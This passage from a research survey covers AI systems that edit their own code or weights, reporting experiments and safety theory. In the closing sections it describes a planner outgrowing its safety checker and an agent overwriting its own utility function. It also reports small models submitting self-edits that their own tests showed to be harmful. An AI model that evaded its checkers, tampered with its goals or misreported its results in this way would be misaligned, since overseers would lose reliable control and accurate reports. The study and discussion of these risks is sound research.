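3. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reads the log of the failed attempt, along with the results of hidden tests, and proposes a general improvement to the agent.
4. The parent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, implements the proposal in a copy of its own code.
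5. The system tests this child on ten tasks and, if it does well enough, on a larger set of about 60.
6. It discards children that don't work and adds working ones to the archive.

The probability of picking a given parent is proportional to

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

where s is the parent's score, c is the number of children it already has, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. An agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no children and 0.1 if it has four. A childless agent that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.05. Strong agents therefore get most of the turns, but the weaker ones keep a chance.

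On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds. In two restricted versions of the system, the best score was 39% when the initial agent edited every descendant, and 23% when there was no archive and the system always edited the latest working agent. The six runs in He's paper cover all three versions on both SWE-bench and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

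Even the full system can't edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, so no edit can damage them.

### How often an edited agent still works

He counted the share of attempts that produced a working agent, which is a direct measure of viability.

| Who edits | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits itself | 49% | 75% |
| The initial agent edits every descendant | 33% | 23% |

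On SWE-bench, self-edits and the initial agent's edits produced working agents at similar rates in the first half of the run (43% and 42%). In the second half, the rate rose to 55% for self-edits and fell to 23% for the initial agent's edits.

Each half has only about 40 attempts, so the rise could easily be chance, and even the fall isn't conclusive. Better evidence comes from 322 attempts on both benchmarks, for which He compared viability with the parent's score. When the initial agent did the editing, higher-scoring parents were much less likely to have working children. By He's estimate, if one parent had a 42% chance of producing a working child, a parent scoring ten percentage points higher would have about a 22% chance. Self-editing agents showed no such decline. Many of these attempts share ancestors, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of attempts suggests.

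The initial agent never changed, so its editing ability did not decline. The likely explanation is that its descendants drifted away from the kind of code it could handle. The weight editor MEND failed in a similar way, when a series of edits moved a model outside the range the editor was tested in.

A self-editing agent might keep working as its code changes because it is particularly suited to editing its own code, or because it has become a better programmer in general. The logs can't show which explanation is right, because the same agent is both the editor and the thing being edited, so both change together. An experiment could distinguish the two by having an equally capable agent from a different lineage do the editing.

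He compares the result to mutational robustness in evolutionary biology. If many mutations are fatal, organisms whose offspring tolerate mutation leave more surviving descendants, so the population becomes more tolerant over time. The sorting programs that survived 250 random changes showed that the same can happen to software. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, only working agents can become parents, which favours agents that are easy to edit.

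But this kind of selection can't be the whole explanation, because only working agents became parents in the fixed-editor runs too, and viability on SWE-bench still fell. Self-editing differs in that the editor changes along with the code.

Higher viability can speed up the search only modestly, because 43% of attempts already produce a working agent. An editor that never broke anything would produce 2.3 times as many from the same number of attempts.

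Whether an agent still works after an edit may also depend on the purpose of the edit. In some SWE-bench rounds, the system replaced the failed task with a goal written by its designers, such as preventing the agent from exceeding the amount of text its model can read. Of 34 attempts with this goal, six (18%) produced a working agent that did well enough to reach the larger test, compared with 40% of other attempts. All six reduced the problem. One possible reason so few succeeded is that the code that manages the model's input affects everything else the agent does.

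### Tasks gained and lost

An agent can keep working and still lose abilities. In the self-editing run on SWE-bench, He found that a typical edit fixed about 7 of the 58 tasks that both parent and child attempted, and broke about 6. For a parent that solved 23 of the 58, that loss is about a quarter of the tasks it solved.

Some of these changes are due to luck, because the system tested each agent only once. He estimates from the run without an archive that luck typically moves the difference between two scores by at most 3.3 percentage points. If luck affects each task independently, it would account for about two repairs and two breakages. Most of the changes therefore seem real.

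Edits in the self-editing run raised the score by 1.1 points on average. The average change was −0.7 points with the fixed editor and +0.1 without the archive. Individual edits in the self-editing run varied far more than these averages did, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points, or about 6.4 after allowing for chance.

Edits by better agents did not raise scores more than edits by weaker agents, and the average gain fell by about two points every ten generations. Self-editing therefore seems to have preserved the ability to produce agents that run, without making the typical edit more useful.

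### How selection can raise the score

Selection could explain most of the rise from 20% to 50% even if the average edit achieves almost nothing. In the run without an archive, which had no selection, every working child replaced its parent, whether it was better or worse, and the score never exceeded 23.3% in 80 rounds. He calculated that this would be unlikely if the average working edit had raised the score by more than about half a point.

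He then simulated the three SWE-bench runs, assuming that the effects of edits averaged zero but varied as much as they did in the logs. The simulations also used the logs' viability rates and the system's rules for choosing parents.

| Run | Best score observed | Median best score in simulations | Range of the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edits itself | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Initial agent edits every descendant | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
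| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

Suppose an agent scores 20% and writes ten working edits whose true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The best of the ten will typically raise the score by about ten points, and the next round can start from there. Selecting the best edit gives a real gain, as long as the tests can identify it, because the edits have real effects, some good and some bad. In the earlier example, all 100 of the editor's changes were useless, so the winner only looked better.

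The simulations show only that selection among such edits could have produced the scores on its own. Their viability rates and variation came from the same runs they were meant to match, which makes a match easier to achieve.

The simulated ranges for self-editing and for the fixed editor overlap so much that the difference between their single-run final scores of 50% and 39% could be largely luck. The evidence that self-editing keeps agents viable is stronger than the evidence that it produces better agents in the end.

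It's also unclear how much of the gain requires an archive of many versions, because removing the archive also removed selection. A simpler system could keep only the best version so far and edit it repeatedly. It would still benefit from selection, but it could get stuck on a local peak of the kind the NK model describes. None of the six runs tested this.

All six runs used the same two language models, both from 2024, and most lasted 80 rounds. Better models might break fewer tasks per edit.

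### Whether an edit fixes the failure that prompted it

An agent that understood its failures should repair the one it had just examined more often than the others. The logs allow a fair test of this because the system picked the failure to examine at random from the parent's failures. If the pick made no difference to the edit, the child should repair the examined task about as often as the parent's other failed tasks.

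He found 145 edits that he could test this way. They repaired the chosen task 12 times (8.3%), when about 16 repairs would be expected if the choice made no difference. The repair rate for the other tasks was 11.6%. The difference could be due to chance, but if the chosen tasks had a real advantage of ten percentage points, it would almost certainly have shown up.

An edit aimed at one failure can still help the chosen task no more than the others if it removes a cause shared by all of the agent's failures. The system also prompts o1 for general improvements, and the agent that writes the code isn't given the failure itself. Three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting a whole file. This is sensible, but o1 might have suggested it after almost any failure.

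He also ran experiments in which he gave the editor the failure. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions by following a short set of instructions. He then gave it one question it had got wrong, along with the correct answer, and it revised the instructions. With the revised instructions, the model answered that question correctly 52% of the time, compared with 27% for the other questions it had got wrong.

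On average, however, the revisions lowered the score by 19 points, because they fixed about 10 failures but made about 44 correct answers wrong. Only 4 of the 27 revisions raised the score.

Much of the damage came from rewording a single line, which told the model to keep its reasoning short and end with the answer in a fixed format. Revisions that reworded the line lowered the score by 26 points on average, compared with 4.9 for those that kept it. More than half of the broken answers failed because the model ran out of space before answering, used another format, or left out the final line, not because the content was wrong. When He gave the model more space and accepted other formats, the average loss shrank to 9.8 points, so part of the damage was a mismatch with the scoring program rather than worse reasoning.

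The line was a crystalline part of the system, because other software depended on its exact wording. In a second study, He put the line where the editor could not change it. Revisions of the same kind then lowered accuracy on held-out questions by 0.2 to 1.0 points. The two studies differed in other ways, so locking the line may not account for the whole improvement. But it is an easy precaution, and the model could still revise everything else.

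Locking the line prevented damage but did not produce gains. After eight rounds of revision, with a check to reject harmful changes, average accuracy rose by at most 0.6 points. It rose by 13 to 15 points when He had planted a faulty rule in the instructions, telling the model to round arithmetic answers to the nearest ten. Self-editing seems to help most when many failures share one cause that the editor can change.

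The editor also has to recognize the cause of a failure. In the first study, another planted rule told the model to write counts in words, which the scoring program marked as wrong. The model saw 12 failures caused by this rule and wrongly attributed six of them to not having followed it. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

Restricting the editor to the faulty part of the code can help a great deal. In He's experiment, the editor worked on an agent that answers questions about a shop's database, with bugs planted in its code. Accuracy on held-out questions rose by 4.4 points when the editor could rewrite everything, and by 11.2 points when it could change only the part responsible for the failure. The restricted edits broke more correct answers (about 5%, compared with 0.3%). More than half of the unrestricted rewrites left the agent unchanged.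 He chose the part using knowledge of the correct code, which a real editor wouldn't have.

### Hyperagents and the ability to edit the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to turn failures into instructions for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor that can change this procedure too. The successor combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which writes the edits, in a single program. The meta agent can rewrite any part of that program, including itself. Eurisko failed at this kind of change, but the newer system has better models and an archive of earlier versions, so it can return to one of them if a version can no longer write edits.

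Self-editing systems need better models to write their edits. In preliminary tests, *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tried to run Hyperagents with three open models, including the very large DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models produced only empty or broken patches, so the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead. The program was the same each time, so whether a self-editing system works depends on the model editing the code as much as on the code itself.

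### Predicting a harmful edit before testing it

Hyperagents normally finds out that an edit was harmful only by running the edited agent, which is expensive. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, added a predictor called the Improvement Dynamics Model. It is a program that gives a language model the parent's code and results, the proposed edit and the history of earlier edits. The language model then forecasts what will happen on each task. For coding tasks, there are four possible outcomes:

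- the new agent solves the task
- it produces a patch that fails the tests
- it finishes without producing a patch
- it doesn't finish

The last three all score zero but need different repairs. An agent that never finishes is probably no longer viable, while one whose patch fails may only need a better method.

If the predicted score, corrected for the predictor's usual bias, is lower than the parent's actual score, the meta agent receives the forecast and gets one chance to revise its edit. The system then tests the result regardless of the second forecast, so a mistaken forecast can't block a good edit.

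In one case, the meta agent made the program invalid by leaving part of an edited prompt outside its quotation marks. It detected the error but reached its limit on tool calls before it could finish the repair. The predictor gave every task an 88% chance of not finishing, which triggered a revision. The meta agent then fixed the quotation marks and checked the syntax, and the new version solved 11 tasks. A syntax check would have caught this error with almost no computation. The predictor is more useful for edits that run but have little effect. For example, it predicted that cleaning up one formatting fault in research papers would leave most results unchanged, and the meta agent then extended the clean-up to other stray text.

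Xie and colleagues tested the final agents on 166 held-out programming tasks, with five runs of each method. The initial agent solved 27 of them, or about 16%. The median result was 36 tasks (22%) for Hyperagents alone and 49 (30%) with the predictor.

The runs with the predictor also used more than three times as many tokens, so this comparison partly reflects extra computing. When Xie and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tokens, the predictor still had an advantage of about 11%. This advantage was measured using the best score so far on the tasks that guided the edits, averaged over the run.

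Reconsidering each edit, even without a forecast, may explain much of the improvement. Xie and colleagues tested this by asking the meta agent to reconsider every edit with no new information. The table shows how the edited agents did on ten preliminary tasks and how many solved at least four, the minimum for reaching the full test.

| Method | Average score on preliminary tasks | Agents that reached the full test | Tokens per run |
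|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents alone | 17% | 5% | 49 million |
| Second look at every edit, no forecast | 29% | 35% | 139 million |
| Forecast, with revision of doubtful edits | 30% | 45% | 170 million |
| Forecast, with revision of every edit | 37% | 57.5% | 208 million |

Rereading edits before testing them, without a forecast, raised the average score almost as much as the forecast did when the system revised only doubtful edits. With that forecast method, the best score so far, averaged over a run, was 4.4 points higher than with rereading alone, but the 95% interval runs from −6.5 to 9.3. The benefit of rereading is therefore clearer than the benefit of the forecast. Forecasts seemed to help when the system revised every edit, although this used the most tokens.

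The system also modifies its predictor. Every five generations, the meta agent proposes a new version, which makes forecasts for the next five edits while the old version stays in use. The new version replaces the old one only if it forecasts task results more accurately and its errors in predicting the overall score are no larger. In the coding runs, 19 of 28 proposed versions forecast task results better than the version in use. The other nine did not, so adopting every proposal would often have made the predictor worse.

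Some of the accepted changes corrected the predictor's overconfidence. In one run, the first update required a concrete reason for any predicted chance of success above 70%, and the second raised the estimated risk that an agent would not finish. A later comparison used an old edit and a programming exercise that the edited agent had failed. The original predictor had given the agent a 57% chance of success, and an updated one gave it 32%.

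A predictor can also work with new agents. Xie and colleagues took one that had developed alongside agents for reviewing papers and training simulated robots, and gave it to agents that graded mathematical proofs. The median accuracy of these agents on 100 held-out tasks was four points higher than with a new predictor and eight points higher than with none. The four-point difference is only four tasks, so it could be luck. Xie and colleagues had deliberately chosen a predictor with few rules specific to its original subjects, which probably made the transfer easier.

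## Experiments with models that rewrite their own weights

The agents in the last set of experiments edited only the program around a language model, not the model itself. Weights are harder to edit than code, because a programmer can look up what a line of code means, while a single weight usually has no meaning on its own. Developers normally use an optimiser to change them. In November 2026, however, two research groups reported that a language model can inspect a network's weights, look for the cause of a fault and write new values itself. One group had a model edit a much weaker one, and the other had each model edit a copy of itself.

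### A stronger model as the editor

Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) call this weight-space programming, a term they introduced in a blog post on 2 November 2026, according to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026). In one of the MIT experiments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with about 800 million weights. The small model often repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

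Astra read the small model's answers to practice problems and examined its weights with Python code. It traced the repetition to one direction in the weights of layers 15 and 19, and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, without any training. A Russian news report, *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), gives these results:

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
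|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 score | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the limit | 93% | 33.1% |
| GSM8K score (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval score (following instructions) | 21% | 62.3% |

The edit probably didn't teach the model any mathematics. An unfinished answer scores nothing, so a model that stops looping can score higher using abilities it already had. The MIT group also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely looped, and found no significant improvement. That model's mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove. Similarly, editing instructions in He's experiments produced large gains when one planted fault caused many failures, and almost none otherwise.

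A higher score doesn't show that the editor understood the weights, because the editor may have found a good change by search, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns. The paper points out that the editor in the MIT work could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear), but could when shown how their attention layers behaved. Understanding matters mainly for side effects that the tests miss, because only an editor that knows what a weight does can foresee them.

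*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) limits search by auditing the editor's computation and capping the size of its edits. Under these limits, models could write working control networks from scratch, but they lacked the precision to patch faults in existing networks or to compress large language models without "catastrophic collateral damage". Creating a new network may be easier in one respect, because the editor has no existing abilities to preserve.

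Other researchers have followed up on the MIT work. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) is a replication with Anthropic's Claude. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) found that models could write a strategy for simple video games as a Python program before they could write one directly as weights. This fits the view that weights are harder to edit than code.

### Four models edit themselves

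Fan and colleagues removed the stronger model. They gave each of four Qwen3.5 models, with about 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights, a session to improve its own weights.

At the start, the model received its graded answers to 256 mathematics problems. It could then run Python code up to 200 times to read its weights and replace most of them. It could also run the network 20 times. Some runs were paired tests of the edited and unedited weights on practice problems, and others returned hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. The software blocked any code that calculated gradients, which an optimiser needs to calculate how to change each weight. It also blocked the model from multiplying a whole matrix by one number, since this can act like changing how random its answers are. Another 1,000 problems were held out from every session.

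All four models had much the same visible fault as the one Astra edited. Many of their answers hit the token limit, but nearly all the answers they finished were right. The table shows the results of the main sessions, including two for the 27B model with different limits on answer length.

| Model | What it did | Accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | Made no edit; 90% of its code runs failed | Unchanged |
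| 4B | Changed up to 240 blocks of weights, then withdrew everything | Unchanged |
| 9B | Changed 23 blocks and submitted the edit | 47.5% → 0% |
| 27B, limit of 16,384 tokens | Changed ten matrices, then withdrew the edit | Unchanged |
| 27B, limit of 4,096 tokens | Changed two matrices and submitted the edit | 57.2% → 58.3% |

The 2B model wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights" and never ran a test. The 4B model ran 17 paired tests, and in every one the unedited model solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited model solved none. The 4B model kept adding edits anyway and withdrew them only at the end of the session.

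The 9B model also tested its edits, but only on problems it already got wrong. This paired test couldn't reveal a regression, because the unedited model had no correct answers to lose. The model concluded that its changes had either made things worse or done nothing, but submitted them anyway. The edited model no longer worked, and answered every held-out problem with garbled text that ran to the length limit.

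In its session with the longer limit, the 27B model tested an edit on ten problems where it had looped, and the edit helped. On a broader set of thirty problems, the edit made almost no difference, so the model withdrew it. The shorter limit made tests quicker, which let the model run 15 paired tests instead of five.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to rewrite oneself emerges with scale. The evidence for this is thin, since each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights. At the token limit that all four models shared, the 27B model also failed to improve itself. It succeeded only with a shorter limit, which the smaller models were never given. The models did clearly differ in how they used their results. The 27B model dropped edits that its tests didn't support, while the 9B model submitted such an edit.

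### The size and direction of an edit

The edit that the 27B model submitted had a direction that it had measured. It averaged the hidden states at layer 8 over 20 answers that finished and over 20 that ran out of tokens. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of one, gave a direction u. It then changed the two matrices W through which layer 8 writes its output:

W′ = W − 0.05uuᵀW

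This edit shrinks the part of the layer's output along u by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if the output is (3, 4) and u points along the first coordinate, the new output is (2.85, 4). In the real model, the edit changed one matrix by 0.6% of its norm and the other by 0.1%.

The 4B and 9B models started instead by adding random noise to parts of the network, typically 0.01 per weight. In one group of the 9B model's matrices, the weights are typically about 0.012 or smaller. Noise of 0.01 would change such a matrix by at least 80% of its norm, more than 100 times the relative size of the 27B model's edit. Chen and colleagues found that noise of 0.006 on every weight reduced Qwen2.5-7B's coding score to zero. Noise in only some of the matrices should do less damage, and the models differ, but edits this large could easily have exceeded what the 4B and 9B models tolerate.

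Measuring a direction did not ensure that an edit based on it would help. The 27B model first edited layers 56 and 48, where the difference between finished and unfinished answers was largest. In every test that used more than ten problems, these edits failed to help, and in most they did harm. In one test, they fixed one answer and broke six. The model then proposed that the habit might start earlier in the network, and moved its edits to layer 8. Most of its informed edits failed, but in tests rather than in use.

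The successful edit also raised accuracy less on held-out problems than in the model's own tests. On 39 practice problems, it raised accuracy from 22.4% to 29.6%, a gain of about seven points. On 490 held-out problems with eight answers each, the gain was 1.1 points, just large enough to be statistically significant. Part of the difference may come from the longer token limit in the held-out test, which fewer answers reached. The model had also used the practice problems to find the edit, which tends to inflate the score on those problems.

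### A check before submission

Fan and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment with an added check. When the 27B model selected an edit to keep, the software tested it on 256 reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model could also compare up to four edits side by side. The table lists the eight sessions, with changes in percentage points.

| Session | Edit | Change on reserved problems | Decision | Change on held-out problems |
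|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timing setting raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +0.5 |
| 2 | One direction in layer 63 reversed and strengthened | +6.6 | Submitted | +4.0 |
| 3, 4, 7 | None kept | – | Withdrew | – |
| 5 | Decay rate changed in layer 62 | +0.2 | Withdrew | – |
| 6 | Decay rate changed in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrew | – |
| 8 | Timing setting raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +6.6 |

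The timing setting belongs to a type of layer that keeps a fading record of earlier text. According to the model's own explanation, raising the setting makes the record fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain in session 1 could be. As with Astra's edit, accuracy improved largely because the model finished more of its answers. With the edit from session 8, the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, slightly more than accuracy rose. In 3,920 pairs of answers, the model was right only with the edit in 439 and only without it in 182. Some of those 182 losses are due to chance, because the same weights with the same seed do not always produce the same answer.

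The edit from session 2 shows that a strong change can help if it is narrow enough. It subtracted five times the layer's output along one direction, which in the two-number example turns (3, 4) into (−12, 4). If a matrix's output were spread evenly over 5,000 directions, this would change the matrix by only about 7% of its norm. Random noise, by contrast, spreads its change over all the directions.

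The check on reserved problems was good at stopping useless edits but poor at ranking the others. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 had the same result in the check, but one gained 0.5 points on the held-out problems and the other gained 6.6. The check allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, a quarter of the held-out test's limit, and each result had a margin of error of more than two points. Fan and colleagues did not run the held-out test on withdrawn edits, so nobody knows whether the model also withdrew good ones. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, a strict test on a few dozen problems rejected almost every good change.

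The sessions also did not build on one another. Each started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before it. The software compared each new edit with the original model, not with the edit already in use, so a worse edit could replace a better one. Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use only rises over the eight sessions, from 57.2% to 63.8%, but if session 8 had come before session 2, it would have fallen from 63.8% to 61.3%. Three edits of different quality, submitted in random order, would go from worst to best one time in six.

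Nobody has shown what happens when these edits are combined. Sessions 2 and 8 both dealt with answers that ran too long, so their gains might overlap, or the two edits together might make the model stop too early. The editor itself did not change, because it ran on the original weights throughout. The held-out problems were all mathematics, so they don't show how the edits affected the model's other abilities.

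### Repairing a damaged copy

A failed attempt at self-improvement is hard to interpret because the model may have edited badly or there may have been nothing to fix. Fan and colleagues therefore also deliberately damaged a copy of the 27B model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 of 64 with random noise. Each row produces one of the numbers that this part of the layer adds to the hidden state.

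Only very strong noise broke the model. The researchers tried three strengths on 24 easy problems, with four answers to each. The undamaged model got 69.8% right. It scored 70.8% with noise at 20 times the normal spread of the weights, and 66.7% at 60 times. With so few problems, chance could easily produce these differences. At 200 times, the score was zero. The model therefore failed somewhere between 60 and 200 times, and a tester who stopped at 60 would have seen almost no warning. Chen and colleagues found the same long tolerance and sudden failure when they added noise to all the weights in their networks.

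The repair sessions used the strongest noise. The editor was told that some values in the copy were corrupted, but not which ones or how. The 27B model first found that the copy's hidden states grew sharply from layer to layer, but its initial diagnosis of a fault in the earliest layers was wrong. After several failed edits, it compared the largest and median weights in each of many matrices. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 times the median in the others.

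The model then limited the extreme weights. An early attempt with a limit of five times the median made the copy worse. A limit of 15 times worked, and the model submitted it. It applied this limit to the damaged matrix and also to 19 healthy ones in the first 11 layers, because it believed that the damage was more widespread. Fan and colleagues later tested the parts of this repair separately on 200 held-out problems:

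| Version of the copy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 58.5% |
| Damaged | 0% |
| Full repair, 20 matrices | 33.0% |
| Limit applied to the damaged matrix only | 55.0% |
| Limit applied to the 19 healthy matrices only | 0.5% |

The unnecessary changes lowered the repaired copy's score by 22 points, even though the full repair altered just 0.013% of the weights in the matrices it touched. The model's paired tests compared the repaired copy with the damaged one, which solved no problems, so any partial repair looked like an improvement. To find the mistake, the model would have had to test the parts of the repair separately. The instructions for the sessions with reserved problems do include this step.

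After the repair, the eight rows still held random numbers instead of their original values, and their combined size was about ten times normal. But noise at 20 times the normal spread had done no visible harm, so the limit only had to bring the rows back into a range where the rest of the network could still work. The copy had failed because eight huge numbers were added to its hidden state, and it seems to need very little of the information those rows once held.

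The repair also helped on tasks that were not used to find it. On 600 problems with images, the damaged copy scored 7.3%, the repaired copy 70.2% and the undamaged model 84.3%. This is good evidence that the model had fixed the underlying fault rather than just fitting the copy to the practice problems.

The smaller models all failed at the same task with copies of themselves. The 4B model identified layer 21 as damaged when the damage was in layer 15. The 9B model's code printed the spread of each matrix, and the damaged matrix's spread was eight times larger than any other, but the model's response did not mention this. This comparison supports the claim about scale better than the self-improvement sessions do because all four sizes worked under the same conditions, though each model had only one session.

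However, the undamaged model did all the reasoning and coding for the repair, and the damaged weights ran only in the tests. The damaged model could not have done this work itself, because it answered none of its 64 starting problems correctly and mostly wrote broken text. Anyone with an undamaged model could copy its weights back and restore the full 58.5%, but the experiment withheld that option to test whether the model could diagnose a fault. The result supports keeping an intact version as the editor, much like the backup controller in the Simplex architecture, but it does not show that a broken system can recover unaided.

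### An agent that edits itself between tasks

In everyday use, a self-modifying system would make each change to the version produced by the last one. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, using the 27B model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The paper shares several authors with the self-rewriting study and appeared two days later, so it extends that work but does not independently replicate it. Neither paper reports a replication by another group.

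The agent had up to 50 steps per task and 512 tokens per reply. About 46% of its replies reached the token limit before naming an action, which wasted the step. The software passed the last 30 characters of the unfinished reply to the simulation as if they were a command, and showed them to the agent as its previous action at the next two steps. This made the next reply more likely to run over. The next step was wasted 27% of the time after a step with an action, compared with 80% after six or more wasted steps in a row.

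This fault came from a poor fit between a wordy model, a tight limit, and a program that fed fragments back into the prompt. A higher limit or a cleaner record of past actions might also have reduced the waste, but the researchers allowed the agent to change only the weights.

Fan and colleagues let the agent edit its weights between periods of work, in sessions they call nights. Each night, the agent received a record of 128 practice tasks and had 20 rounds of tests or hidden-state readings. Before the agent kept an edit, the software compared the edited and unedited versions on 256 reserved tasks. Kept edits became part of the model that worked the next day and edited itself the next night.

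The agent kept one edit in four nights. On the second night, it calculated a direction from the hidden states behind concise replies and replies that were too long. Weakening this direction in the last layer had no clear effect, and neither did an edit to layer 48. Weakening it in layer 16 seemed to make replies slightly longer, so the agent strengthened it there instead. The final edit multiplied that layer's output along the direction by 11, which in the two-number example would turn (3, 4) into (33, 4). The agent found the right layer and sign by testing, after its first ideas had failed, which supports the warning that a good edit can come from search.

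This edit reduced the share of wasted steps on held-out tasks by 6.4 points, from 45.9% to 39.5%, close to the 6.3 points predicted from the reserved tasks. With 48 attempts per task, the agent completed 45.2% of its attempts at the held-out tasks, up from 41.6% before the edit, a gain of 3.6 points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.2). It completed 60% of the tasks more often than before and 29% less often. Some of those losses are probably luck, but the average gain could also hide real regressions on particular tasks.

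Better tests may explain why the second night succeeded when the first had not. On the first night, a typical comparison covered 16 tasks and reported only how many the agent completed. At a success rate of 42%, luck typically moves such a score by about 12 percentage points. The researchers then required comparisons on short runs to cover at least 64 tasks, and added more precise measures such as the share of wasted steps. The reserved tasks proved useful on the fourth night, when the agent completed more tasks in its own tests but showed no gain on the reserved ones, so it withdrew the edit.

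The mandatory check also protected the 9B model. In the self-rewriting study, that model submitted an edit that ruined it. In the household experiment, it edited two blocks of weights without running any tests. The software compared the result with the unedited model before accepting the edit, and the 9B model then withdrew it.

From the third night on, the edited model did the editing. It still wrote working code, ran tests and withdrew edits that failed them, so the change had not destroyed those abilities. It found no further improvement, but neither had the original model on the first night. Four nights are too few to tell whether the edit made the model a better or worse editor. Fan and colleagues describe the process as stable and continual, without collapse, but only one edit had been accepted. This is a much easier test than the knowledge-editing experiments, in which thousands of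 successive edits ruined models.

### Training on self-written notes

SEAL, short for Self-Adapting Language Models, takes a different approach, in which the model writes its own training material and leaves the calculation of new weights to ordinary training. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes how this system, also from MIT, works:

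1. The model reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as facts that follow from the text. It may also choose training settings, such as the size of each step.
2. Training on these notes makes a small change to the model's weights.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system keeps the notes that led to better answers and trains the model to write more notes like them.

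In one test, Qwen2.5-7B could answer about 33% of the questions before it had studied the passages. El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that SEAL's own notes were more useful for this training than notes written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A model that trains on its own notes can't push its weights in a wildly wrong direction as easily as one that adds noise to them, because training moves the weights only in directions that make the notes more likely. But the model has little control over what else the change affects.

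El Español reports that repeated self-edits caused catastrophic forgetting, in which a model's performance on earlier tasks falls considerably as it learns new ones. SEAL's developers warn that without an explicit way to retain knowledge, self-modification can overwrite valuable information. Even if each update removed only 5% of what the model still remembered from a passage, about half would be gone after 14 updates.

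The way SEAL rewards its notes may contribute to the forgetting. Notes earn a reward when the updated model does better on the passage it has just studied, so two sets of notes that teach the new passage equally well get the same reward even if one erases much more of the old material. A paired test on earlier passages would reveal the difference, but it would need more questions with every update. With five questions per passage, the hundredth update would need 495 questions to cover the 99 earlier passages, and the system would have to ask them again for each candidate set of notes. Testing a random sample of the old questions would require fewer questions but could miss the loss of a single passage.

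## Evidence on goals and safeguards after self-modification

Most of the experiments so far measured task performance, and a good mathematics score doesn't show whether a model would still refuse to write malware. Theory gives reasons both for and against expecting goals and safeguards to survive a change. Since 2025, researchers have also measured the safety of agents before and after they modify themselves.

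### When one part outgrows another

Many safeguards are components that check the rest of the system. In *Robustness to scale*, the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant argues that a safety design should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the system's abilities change. He distinguishes three cases:

- **Scaling up:** the design should not rely on the system being too weak to get round its restrictions.
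- **Scaling down:** it should not rely on the system being nearly perfect.
- **Relative scale:** it should not rely on the system's parts being about equally capable.

A system that acts only when simulated people would approve could fail by scaling down. If it relies on a chain of ten simulated judgements and each is independently right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022) argues that scaling down matters more than it first appears.

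Relative scale matters most for self-modification, because an edit rarely improves every part equally. Garrabrant's example is a system in which one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems. Suppose one plan in 10,000 does harm that the checker can't detect and also scores higher than any sound plan. A planner that considers 100 plans finds one of these about 1% of the time. After an upgrade, it considers 100,000 plans, almost always finds a harmful one, and proposes it because it scores highest. The checker is still as accurate on any given plan, so repeating its old tests would not reveal the problem.

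One reader of the post replied that designers can often measure the parts' relative abilities, and that a model probably changes little from one training update to the next. Another pointed out that two parts with different jobs can improve at different speeds even if they train together. Self-modification makes this harder to manage, because the planner may become too capable for a locked checker to check, but if the system can upgrade the checker, a faulty edit may weaken it.

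### When an agent has reason to keep its goals

An agent could also change its goals directly. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, by Everitt and colleagues, describes a chess-playing agent that earns reward for winning. A bug in the game's text interface lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the top score. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates future outcomes.

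Suppose the agent values reward at each step 10% less than at the step before, so a constant reward is worth ten times its per-step value in total. The agent earns an average of 0.5 per step by playing well. If it stopped trying to win, it would earn 0.1 per step by its original standard.

| Type of agent | How it judges the change | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
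| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have afterwards | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its current utility function, assuming that it will play as before | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, taking into account how it will play afterwards | 5 | 1 |

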